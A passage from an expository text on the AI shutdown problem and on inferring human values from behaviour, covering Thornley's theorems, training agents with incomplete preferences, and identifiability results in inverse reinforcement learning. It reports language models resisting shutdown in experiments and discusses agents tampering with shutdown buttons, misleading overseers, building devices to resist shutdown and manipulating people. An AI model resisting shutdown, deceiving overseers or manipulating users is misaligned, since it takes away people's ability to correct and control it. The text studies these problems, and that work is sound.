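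| Pareto Indifference | Trajectories with the same utility at each timestep and the same shutdown time are equally good | | | Yes |
| Patience | The agent will accept a loss at one timestep for a large enough gain later, and will refuse a gain that costs too much later | | | Yes |

The First Theorem doesn't need Completeness because it assumes the agent already has a preference about the button. Backward Induction lets us treat each action as a lottery between staying on and shutting down. The two indifference conditions ensure that each outcome is equally good whichever action led to it. Better Chances then implies that an agent that prefers to stay on also prefers a 90% chance of staying on to a 50% chance.

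### Where the proofs use Completeness

The Second Theorem has a short proof, which starts by assuming that the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, and prefers X+ to X.

- The agent has no preferential gaps, so it is indifferent between X and Y (Completeness).
- It weakly prefers X+ to X and X to Y, so it weakly prefers X+ to Y (Transitivity).
- If it also weakly preferred Y to X+, then it would weakly prefer X to X+, because it weakly prefers X to Y (Transitivity). But it prefers X+ to X.
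- So it prefers X+ to Y.

The other parts of the theorem follow in the same way. Option Set Independence lets us use the same preferences throughout without specifying which other options are available.

Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, and it discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either case. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least when the trajectories are the same length.

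Six short trajectories and six long ones make 36 pairs of a short trajectory with a long one. Suppose the agent has no preference between a short trajectory with 3 facts and a long one with 3. By the Second Theorem, it prefers a long trajectory with 4 facts to the short one, and prefers the short one to a long trajectory with 2. So for each short trajectory, there is at most one long trajectory where the agent has no preference between the two, and it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs.

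An agent that only counts facts reaches this limit. Of the other 30 pairs, it prefers the long trajectory in 15 and the short one in 15. By the First Theorem, it would try to prevent a button press in some cases and cause one in others. Real agents won't have such tidy preferences, but any useful agent needs many preferences between trajectories of the same length. Given completeness and transitivity, these imply preferences about when to shut down.

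The Third Theorem uses Completeness to compare a trajectory that continues with one that the button cuts short. The agent must prefer the first, prefer the second or be indifferent, and the proof deals with each case. For example, a patient agent that prefers to continue would give up some utility earlier for enough extra later, and would still prefer the result to shutting down. A preferential gap would be a fourth case, in which neither conclusion follows.

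Suppose a patient fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down after discovering 50 facts and doing nothing for one more timestep before it shuts down. Then it would give up 50 facts at the first timestep to avoid shutting down at the second. The indifference is between trajectories of different lengths, and an agent with a preferential gap there instead of indifference wouldn't have to make this trade.

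### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A fact-finder of this kind prefers 5 facts to 4 when both trajectories are short or both are long, but it has no preference between the short trajectory and the long one in any of the 36 pairs.

This agent is an escape example for Completeness. Its preferences are transitive, because two weak preferences can form a chain only if all three trajectories are the same length. We can extend its preferences to lotteries by having it weakly prefer one lottery to another only if each length is equally likely in both and, for every length, the first gives at least as many facts on average.

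We can turn the Second Theorem into an impossibility theorem by requiring that the agent have no preference between a short trajectory and a long one. Each of these fact-finders then violates only one condition.

| Condition dropped | Fact-finder that violates only this condition |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Prefers more facts within each length, with preferential gaps between lengths |
| Transitivity | Prefers more facts within each length, and is indifferent between any short trajectory and any long one |
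| Option Set Independence | Prefers more facts within each length, and is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one if they are the only options, but otherwise only counts facts |
| Preferences within each length | Is indifferent between all trajectories |
| No preference between lengths | Only counts facts |

The first two agents would make the same choices between any two trajectories. Both would always choose the one with more facts when the lengths were the same, and neither would reliably choose one length over another. As with von Neumann's proof about hidden variables, which assumption fails depends partly on a definition. Such an agent violates Completeness if we call its lack of preference a preferential gap, and Transitivity if we call it indifference. In the 2025 paper, Thornley says that an agent lacks a preference if it would choose at random between the options,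 and counts this as indifference only if improving or worsening either option at all would produce a preference. By this definition, both agents have preferential gaps, so they violate Completeness.

We can also weaken Completeness by degrees. Suppose the agent prefers one trajectory to another of a different length only if it contains at least $k$ more facts, and otherwise has a preferential gap between them. When $k$ is 1, the agent is instead indifferent between trajectories with equal numbers of facts, so its preferences are complete.

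| Extra facts needed, $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with no preference, out of 36 | 6 | 16 | 24 | 30 | 34 | 36 |

All these preferences are transitive, so a little incompleteness removes some of the agent's preferences about shutdown, and more incompleteness removes others. In this example, none are left when $k$ is 6. But the same agent would prefer to stay on if it could then discover a thousand facts. To avoid this, POST requires gaps that no improvement, however large, can overcome. Human preferences are rarely like that. The person at the ice cream shop would presumably choose pistachio if somebody put raisins in the mint.

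### The other conditions

For each condition, Thornley asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would help keep the agent from tampering with the shutdown button.

Two of the First Theorem's conditions are poor candidates. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and Better Chances seems necessary for acting sensibly under uncertainty. An agent might violate Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries and still be useful, but Thornley finds it hard to see how breaking them would block the First Theorem's argument. (The intransitive fact-finder in our table blocks the Second Theorem, but it does so by having the choices of a POST agent.)

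Training agents to be impatient would weaken the Third Theorem. For instance, we could give them a smaller reward for facts they discover later. But a very impatient agent isn't much use, and a more patient one will give up more to control the button. We would have to ensure that tampering always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

Stuart Armstrong's proposal violates Option Set Independence. He adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function, which adjusts the value of shutting down so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Roughly, if the agent could discover at most 10 facts by staying on, shutting down is worth 10 facts. If we add an option that would discover 50, shutting down becomes worth 50, and the agent now prefers shutting down to discovering 10.

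An agent like this acts as though it were certain that nobody will shut it down. Soares and colleagues objected that it has no reason to preserve its ability to respond to the shutdown button. Thornley adds that it will make long-term investments even when it will almost certainly shut down before they pay off. Thornley also objects that Armstrong specifies a utility function but no method for training an agent to have it.

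The most obvious condition to break is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because we could train agents to dislike tampering. Thornley objects to relying on this because the dislike might not be general enough. We could train an agent not to block the button, but it could still build a decoy, mislead us about its behaviour or get another agent to block the button. We couldn't easily tell whether it had learned to avoid tampering in general or only the methods we had trained against. Thornley also objects that the dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

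In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the condition is less plausible once a human has asked the agent to shut down. The First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks. An agent that cares about human preferences may not mind tampering in itself, but may mind it after a request. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what is in its mouth than not, but drops it when told to.

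The agent may also infer from a shutdown request that continuing is more dangerous than it had thought, and so prefer to shut down, even if it still has no objection to tampering in itself.

Neither point would reassure someone who doubts that we can make agents care enough about what humans want. Thornley offers POST as a third line of defence in case we fail to train agents that do what we want or that reliably dislike resisting shutdown. But Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that an agent would resist an urgent request to stop before it caused a catastrophe. Showing that requires further assumptions about how little the agent cares.

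Some evidence suggests that instructions can reduce resistance to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance.

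Some of the apparent resistance may have been confusion about conflicting instructions. The results provide little evidence about agents with more at stake than a list of maths problems, or about methods of resistance that nobody tested.

### Money pumps

Completeness is easier to give up if an agent can do without it and not harm itself. The standard objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can fall for a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it with something worse than it could have had for free.

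Suppose a POST agent has a short trajectory with 4 facts and is offered a long trajectory with 3 facts in exchange. It has no preference between them, so it may accept. It is then offered a short trajectory with 3 facts, and again it may accept. If it accepts both trades, it has exchanged a short trajectory with 4 facts for a short one with 3. An agent that decides each trade by tossing a coin will do this a quarter of the time.

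This argument assumes that the agent is willing to accept trades when it has no preference, and that it judges each trade without regard to its earlier choices. An agent that makes a plan and sticks to it can avoid the loss by refusing 3 facts in a short trajectory after giving up 4. Philosophers call this resolute choice.

Some philosophers, such as Johan Gustafsson, think it is irrational for preferences between two options to depend on what happened in the past. Thornley replies that this hardly matters when we are designing an agent. We only need to know whether an agent can be resolute, and it clearly can, since it can make a plan and stick to it. But we would have to train the agent to be resolute as well as to have incomplete preferences.

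Money pumps could also be a problem if the agent anticipates them and completes its preferences to protect itself. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences would tend to do this even if no one tried to exploit them. The agents they considered keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative.

We can illustrate the argument with the fact-finder. Suppose it is equally likely to get a short trajectory or a long one, each with 3 facts. It can then swap this for a trajectory of the other length with 4 facts. If it keeps what it has, it always ends up with 3 facts. If it commits in advance to accepting either swap, it always gets 4, and the two lengths remain equally likely. The commitment is an improvement for each length, but it makes the agent act as if an extra fact mattered more than the trajectory's length.

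An agent that chooses at random when it lacks a preference would accept the swap half the time anyway, so it gains less, though still something, by committing itself.

Sami Petersen replied to arguments of this kind with a rule for choosing between whole plans, and proved that agents with incomplete preferences can follow it without ending up worse off than necessary. This answers the money pump argument, but it doesn't remove the incentive in our example, because accepting both swaps is also a plan, and a better one than refusing both. How serious this is for POST agents depends on how often they can commit in advance and what they give up by doing so.

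### Further conditions for leaving the button alone

Giving up Completeness blocks the argument that the agent will tamper with the button, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't. In the First Theorem's setting, the agent loses nothing by tampering. By Better Chances, an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down also has no preference between preventing a press and leaving the button alone. It might therefore choose at random and end up preventing the press.

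Thornley gets a positive result by assuming that resisting shutdown has a drawback for the agent. Suppose a badly trained POST agent's only goal is to make paperclips. The table gives the probability of each trajectory length and the total number of paperclips the agent would make.

| | Shuts down after one timestep | Shuts down after two timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90%, 1 paperclip | 10%, 3 paperclips |
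| Resist shutdown | 10%, 0 paperclips | 90%, 2 paperclips |

The agent loses a paperclip by resisting shutdown but usually gains a timestep. On average it makes 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't, so an agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A suitable POST agent compares the two options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives more paperclips at both lengths, so the POST agent allows it.

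It takes several steps to get from POST to this behaviour:

| Result | Conditions that imply it |
|---|---|
| The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to exactly the same lengths | POST, plus three conditions called Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness |
| Neutrality: the agent never pays to make one length more likely than another | The previous result, plus If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts |
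| The agent never resists shutdown when resisting is costly | Neutrality, plus Maximality |

"If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts" is the principle that an agent won't pay to change the odds of different outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour and you have no preference between the flavours on it, you wouldn't bribe the staff to rig the wheel. Thornley expects training to teach agents this anyway, since such payments would waste the user's money.

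Under Maximality, the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the remaining options. Maximality extends the result from choices between two options to choices among three or more.

The cost condition requires that, for each way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every possible length and better for at least one. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time and energy that the agent could spend on its goals instead.

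One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only shutdown button. Having several ways to shut the agent down would deal with most accidents like this.

Another exception arises if successfully resisting shutdown would show the agent that it was more powerful than it had thought. It might then expect to make 10 paperclips instead of 2 at the second timestep. Resisting is now better if the agent survives the first timestep and worse if it doesn't, so Neutrality no longer determines which option it must choose. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. An agent that resisted for this reason would therefore put in very little effort, and would probably fail.

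### Which axiom fails in use?

Neutrality alone leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or $3 at the next timestep, with a 1% chance of shutting down in between. Earning $1 now is better if the agent shuts down, and waiting is better if it doesn't.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions affect the probability of each length. The derivation requires the usual axioms of expected utility within each length, including Completeness, and a way of comparing utilities between lengths. It also uses Transitivity and a version of Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. With suitable utilities, the agent waits for the $3. It behaves much as you might if you were sure you couldn't change your chance of dying at each moment.

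A competent agent never completely rules out any trajectory length, because no evidence could then change its mind. All its real choices are therefore between lotteries that include the same lengths, and an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ can compare any two of these. So an agent that violates Completeness in training has complete preferences when people use it. By choosing between trajectories of definite lengths in training, the agent learns to ignore the probabilities of those lengths later.

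However, neutral agents violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a preference between two lotteries doesn't change if we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Thornley gives an example adapted from Soares and colleagues. An agent has made $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent will probably shut down at the third timestep, but would make another $3 if it stayed on. If the coin lands tails, the agent will stay on for that timestep but make nothing more.

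Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands heads.

| Outcome | Without the robot | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, total $2 | 50% | 50% |
| Heads, shuts down at the third timestep, total $2 | 40% | 10% |
| Heads, stays on for the third timestep, total $5 | 10% | 40% |
| Average total if it stays on for the third timestep | $2.50 | $3.33 |

Building the robot doesn't change the average outcome if the agent shuts down at the third timestep, but it raises the average if the agent stays on, because it makes more of the good lives long. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot. After seeing the coin land heads, however, the agent wouldn't give anything up to resist shutdown.

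The fact-finder that committed itself to both swaps had a similar reason to act in advance. Thornley expects these commitments to require sacrifices from the agent and thinks it won't make them if the sacrifices are large enough. We could also make the sacrifices larger. But violating independence exposes the agent to a different kind of money pump, which might lead it to change its preferences. Thornley replies similarly, and adds that an agent that did change them would probably choose the way that required the smallest sacrifice, which humans would likely notice.

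Ignoring the chance of shutdown can also make agents reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it stays on. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 99%, but it yields an extra dollar whether or not the agent shuts down, so a neutral agent steals. As Thornley points out, we can then turn the agent off and retrain it to dislike stealing, since it won't resist shutdown, but this works only for mistakes we can recover from.

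### Training agents to choose at random

Reinforcement learning usually gives agents no lasting reason to choose at random. If an agent can always tell what state it is in, some policy that always does the same thing in each state earns as much reward as any other. Researchers therefore train POST agents with a method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays a series of games and gets less reward for repeatedly choosing the same trajectory length, but it can't observe or remember which lengths it chose before.

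Suppose an agent plays four games and chooses one of two lengths for each. In each game, it gets a reward of 1 for doing as well as it can at the length it chose, reduced by 10% for each earlier game of the same length. Always choosing the same length earns about 3.44 in total, while tossing a coin each time earns about 3.71 on average. Alternating would earn 3.80, but the agent can't do that without remembering its last choice.

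Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using simple agents in gridworlds, which are small maps where an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. The agents learned to vary how long they ran before shutdown and to collect coins effectively.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained larger neural-network agents and tested them on gridworlds they hadn't seen. Some squares contain a button that makes the game longer. The experiment measures two things:

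$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l, \qquad \text{Usefulness} = \sum_l p_l \, \frac{c_l}{m_l}.$$

Here $p_l$ is the probability that the agent chooses length $l$, $c_l$ is the average number of coins it then collects, and $m_l$ is the most it could expect to collect in that time. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. This score measures whether an agent varies its choices, as POST requires, whereas the theorems use "Neutrality" for a condition on whether the agent would give something up to change the probability of each length.

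On the unseen gridworlds, DReST agents scored 11% higher on Usefulness than ordinary agents when both were trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. With A2C, another standard algorithm, the advantage was 18% in the first version of the paper and 17% in a later revision.

The team also fine-tuned language models, and in April 2026 Cullen and colleagues reported that one had achieved maximum Usefulness and near-maximum Neutrality. An early summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* names the models as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of these results. They repeated the experiments with bigger models, randomized the order of the options and had the models reason before answering. In October 2026 they reported that four models with 8 to 20 billion parameters had learned to be neutral and useful in contexts they hadn't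 been trained on.

An agent's Usefulness score doesn't fall when it chooses a short game over a longer one with more coins. Thorstad considers this a serious drawback. In one example, a game lasts two timesteps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects more coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. We can make the difference in coins as large as we like by making more coins reachable in the longer game.

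The proportion lost is more limited. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time and plays well collects, on average, at least half as many coins as the best possible policy. With ten equally likely lengths, it might collect only a tenth as many.

Thornley expects agents in deployment to face choices where every option leaves some chance of each length, so they wouldn't pick lengths at random like this. They would ignore any effect of their actions on how long they run. This is also a drawback when we want an agent to keep running. For example, a neutral agent won't use any resources to stop a visitor who is about to press the shutdown button by mistake.

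## The rationality assumption in inferring values from behaviour

Training agents not to resist shutdown is a safeguard in case we can't build AI whose goals match people's. One way to build such AI is to have it infer what people value from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this approach, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in 2000. IRL looks for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain a person's behaviour.

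To infer people's values from their behaviour, we have to assume something about how well they act on those values. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that people choose the best option, or that they usually do and otherwise make random mistakes. But real mistakes are often systematic. Someone who presses the snooze button every morning may sincerely want to get up early, but if we assume they are rational, we will infer that they prefer to stay in bed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we could infer if we assumed nothing about rationality.

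### Any values fit any behaviour

A policy $\pi$ describes what a person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as the result of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number from $-1$ to $1$. The planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

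Suppose a woman faces one situation with two possible actions, drinking tea and drinking coffee, and she picks tea. What we can infer about her values depends on her planner.

| Planner | How she chooses | What her choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Picks the drink with the higher reward | Tea is at least as good for her as coffee |
| Anti-rational | Picks the drink with the lower reward | Coffee is at least as good for her as tea |
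| Indifferent | Picks tea whatever the rewards are | Nothing |

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 generalises this. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ return $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. (The theorem adds that if a planner can produce $\pi$ at all, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.)

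The proof is this short because it assumes that every function from reward functions to policies is a possible planner. To avoid the theorem, we have to exclude enough planners that at least one reward function can no longer produce the behaviour we saw. Excluding only planners that ignore the reward wouldn't be enough, because we could still use a planner that returns $\pi$ for $R$ and acts optimally for every other reward function.

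With Arrow's theorem, we looked for an assumption to remove, but here the problem arises because an assumption is missing. We can still express its absence as an axiom that requires an inference method to work whatever the person's planner is, much as unrestricted domain requires a voting rule to work whatever the voters' rankings are. Any assumption about people's rationality weakens this axiom.

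We can't solve the problem by watching the woman for longer, because the theorem holds even if we know her whole policy. This makes it worse than two familiar kinds of ambiguity in IRL. The first kind is harmless. For example, we can't tell whether every reward should be doubled, but the best choices are the same either way. The second kind disappears if we can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments.

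### What a wrong guess can cost

Now suppose a machine has to act on the woman's behalf without knowing her reward function. The regret of a policy is the difference between the reward it earns on average and the reward the best policy would earn:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^* - V_R^\pi.$$

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_R \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi', R} \text{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

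So whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

We can prove this by comparing a reward function with its negative. Changing the sign of every reward turns the best policy into the worst, so

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}.$$

If we choose $R$ to maximise the right side, that side equals the largest possible regret. At least one of the two terms on the left must then be half that regret or more.

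In the example, serving the wrong drink can lead to a loss of up to 2. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to at most 1, and no other method has a better worst case. The proof uses only $R$ and $-R$, so the problem arises even if we only have to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider machines that can influence people. If a woman buys something after seeing a manipulative advertisement, she may be a rational person who now wants it, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgment. Both explanations fit what she does. A machine that gives the first explanation even a small probability may gain by manipulating her, because it can give her a desire that is very easy to satisfy.

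### Simplicity as a substitute for rationality

Scientists also have to choose between many explanations of the same data, and they usually prefer simple ones, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference could replace the assumption of rationality. They measured an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, its Kolmogorov complexity.

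Three pairs of a planner and a reward function fit any policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows $\pi$ whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She values nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
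| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-1$ for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else |

The greedy pair seems sensible in the tea example, because it implies that she likes tea. But it also implies that the person with the snooze button wants to oversleep, and that people who lose their keys or forget someone's birthday want to do so.

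Complexity depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which four conversions are cheap. Three of them turn any pair $(p, R)$ into one of the degenerate pairs, by running $p$ on $R$ to get $\pi$ and then building the degenerate pair from $\pi$. The fourth turns $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. A language $L$ is $c$-reasonable if, for each conversion $F$ and every pair,

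$$K_L(F(p,R)) - K_L(p,R) \leq c,$$

where $K_L$ is complexity in that language. In other words, converting a pair never adds more than $c$ to the length of the shortest program.

Proposition 7 is that, in such a language, each degenerate pair is within $c$ in complexity of the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. The proof is to convert the simplest pair into each degenerate pair.

By Proposition 8, $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ differ in complexity by at most $c$. Both pairs fit the same behaviour because the two sign changes cancel. The bound holds in both directions because changing both signs again gives back the original pair.

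Neither proposition shows that Occam's razor picks a degenerate pair, because the true pair might still be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 is that the pair people would consider reasonable is not close to the simplest. They support it with informal arguments:

- A reasonable planner has to specify people's biases in detail. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The planner would need to include the exact size of this effect, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
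- People disagree about what is rational, and the behaviour doesn't settle whose judgment to use. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people gave different answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of them.
- Philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple way of getting from behaviour to values.

The case against Occam's razor therefore combines proofs with judgments.

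| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner | Proof (Theorem 1) |
| Every policy risks at least half the maximum regret | Proof |
| Degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair | Proof for $c$-reasonable languages (Proposition 7) |
| A pair and its negative are about equally simple | Proof for $c$-reasonable languages (Proposition 8) |
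| Ordinary programming languages are $c$-reasonable for a small $c$ | Informal argument |
| The reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest | Informal argument (Conjecture 9) |

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't seem to work either, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

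### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Occam's razor may be enough. Suppose the shortest way to describe a woman's behaviour is to describe her actual planner and reward function. A degenerate pair would then be slightly more complex, because its shortest description would have to contain the true pair plus instructions for converting that pair into the degenerate one. This is consistent with Proposition 7.

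He also objected to the arguments for Conjecture 9. The true pair's complexity doesn't matter if her behaviour is just as complex. The pair does contain information that her behaviour doesn't, but so does any way of generating the behaviour. Physicists haven't found a complete theory either, but few people take that as evidence against Occam's razor.

Kokotajlo thinks the argument would also undermine physics, where theories explain events by applying laws to initial conditions. We could instead suppose that the universe began empty, with a single law listing everything that then happens. By the reasoning behind Proposition 7, this explanation is nearly as simple as the simplest one.

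Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, which is like predicting what a person will do. Splitting her behaviour into a planner and a reward function is a further step. He also argued that the true pair specifies both what she does and which of her actions are mistakes, so it should take longer to describe than her behaviour alone, unless there is a simple way to work out the mistakes from the behaviour. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, because there would be such a way if the true pair were the simplest. Armstrong accepted that one might exist, but took the fact that nobody had found one as evidence against it.

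Kokotajlo is right that Conjecture 9 is unproved and that Proposition 7 is a problem only if the conjecture holds. Proposition 8 is harder to answer. Even if the true pair is simpler than every degenerate pair, it may not be simpler than its negative. Suppose a programming language has a command for finding the smallest number in a list but none for finding the largest. In that language, it could take less code to describe the woman as minimising $-R$ than as maximising $R$. Whether we concluded that she liked tea would then depend on our choice of language. This wouldn't matter in physics, because a theory with two cancelling minus signs makes the same predictions and we use the whole theory, whereas here we would act on the inferred reward alone.

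Kokotajlo himself suspects that Occam's razor isn't enough, for other reasons. For example, the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour probably won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. It may have many parts, and people would have to argue about which ones an AI should respect and which it should correct.

### Evidence beyond choices

Theorem 1 covers what people say as well as which drinks they pick, because speaking is also behaviour. It would still apply if the woman told us that she meant to order coffee. When somebody objected that we know more about people than what they choose, Armstrong replied that we would still need to know whether people were telling the truth.

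We could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact negatives of each other.

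If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. This would settle the question, provided the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. But nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. Steven Byrnes raised the same difficulty with Armstrong, asking whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

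People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes this kind of judgment from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. We attribute preferences to people so that we can satisfy those preferences, and we could predict someone's behaviour perfectly without knowing how to do that.

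Speech and brain scans can therefore help only if we add an assumption that connects them to values, for example that people usually mean what they say.

### How weak an assumption is enough?

We can weaken the assumption of rationality by degrees, as we did with IIA, and see what remains undetermined.

| Assumption about her | What tea tells us | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| She always picks the best drink | Tea is at least as good as coffee | How much better it is |
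| She is noisily rational | The more often she picks tea, the more she prefers it | The size of the preference, unless we know how noisy she is |
| She has a bias that we know exactly | Depends on the bias | Whatever the bias hides |
| She is more likely to be rational than anti-rational | She probably prefers tea | How much she prefers it, and whether this choice was a mistake |

If she always chooses optimally, we learn little about how she ranks the options she doesn't choose. For example, if she always picks tea from tea, coffee and water, we don't know whether she prefers coffee or water. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that optimal behaviour doesn't in general determine how a person ranks all policies. The only exception is an environment with one state and two actions, like our original example.

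The usual model of noisy rationality, called Boltzmann rationality, makes better options exponentially more likely. In our example,

$$\Pr(\text{tea}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_T - r_C)}},$$

where $r_T$ and $r_C$ are the rewards for tea and coffee, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If she picks tea 73% of the time, then $\beta(r_T - r_C)$ is about 1. She may have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or a weak one and choose carefully. Researchers assume that $\beta$ is positive, which rules out the opposite values. If $\beta$ could be negative, she might prefer coffee and usually pick the worse drink.

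Skalse and Abate show that, if this model is correct, a person's behaviour determines how she ranks every policy. Noise helps because her mistakes show which of the inferior options she prefers. But the ranking holds only in the environment where we watched her. The same behaviour can fit reward functions that favour different policies elsewhere.

If we know how a person's choices are biased, they may reveal her preferences as well as rational choices would, or not at all. Suppose a menu lists tea and then coffee, and we know that half the time a customer takes the first drink without thinking, and otherwise picks the one she prefers. If she picks tea every time, she prefers tea. If she picks it half the time, she prefers coffee. But if we know that she always takes the first drink, her choices reveal nothing about her preferences.

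The weakest assumption in the table only breaks the symmetry between a reward function and its negative. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer either drink, and that her planner doesn't depend on which she prefers. Let $a$ be the probability that she picks what she prefers, $b$ the probability that she picks what she doesn't, and $c$ the probability that she picks tea regardless. Then

$$\Pr(\text{prefers tea} \mid \text{picks tea}) = \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}.$$

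This is more than one half exactly when $a$ is greater than $b$. For example, it is 0.7 if $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 0.2. So for a single choice, we only have to assume that people are rational more often than anti-rational, not that they are usually rational.

This is less useful when there are many choices. Suppose she makes ten separate choices between two options. Her preferences could be any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. If we assume only that she picked what she prefers in at least six of the ten, 386 combinations remain. For any particular choice, she prefers what she picked in about two thirds of these, so we learn something about each choice but can't tell which ones were mistakes. Similarly, Armstrong says that two bits of information would be enough to exclude all three degenerate pairs, but he expects that other pairs almost as bad would then fit.

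### How wrong the assumption can be

Any model of human behaviour that we can write down will be wrong in some way. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors are harmless. Let $f$ be the model we assume and $g$ the true one, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. We observe $g(R)$ and look for a reward function $R'$ such that $f(R') = g(R)$. They call $f$ robust to $g$ if four conditions hold:

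- $R'$ is always equivalent to $R$;
- $f$ can produce any behaviour that $g$ can;
- we would find an equivalent reward function if $f$ were correct;
- $f$ and $g$ are different.

Two reward functions are equivalent by the weaker standard if they have the same optimal policies, and by the stronger standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
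|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
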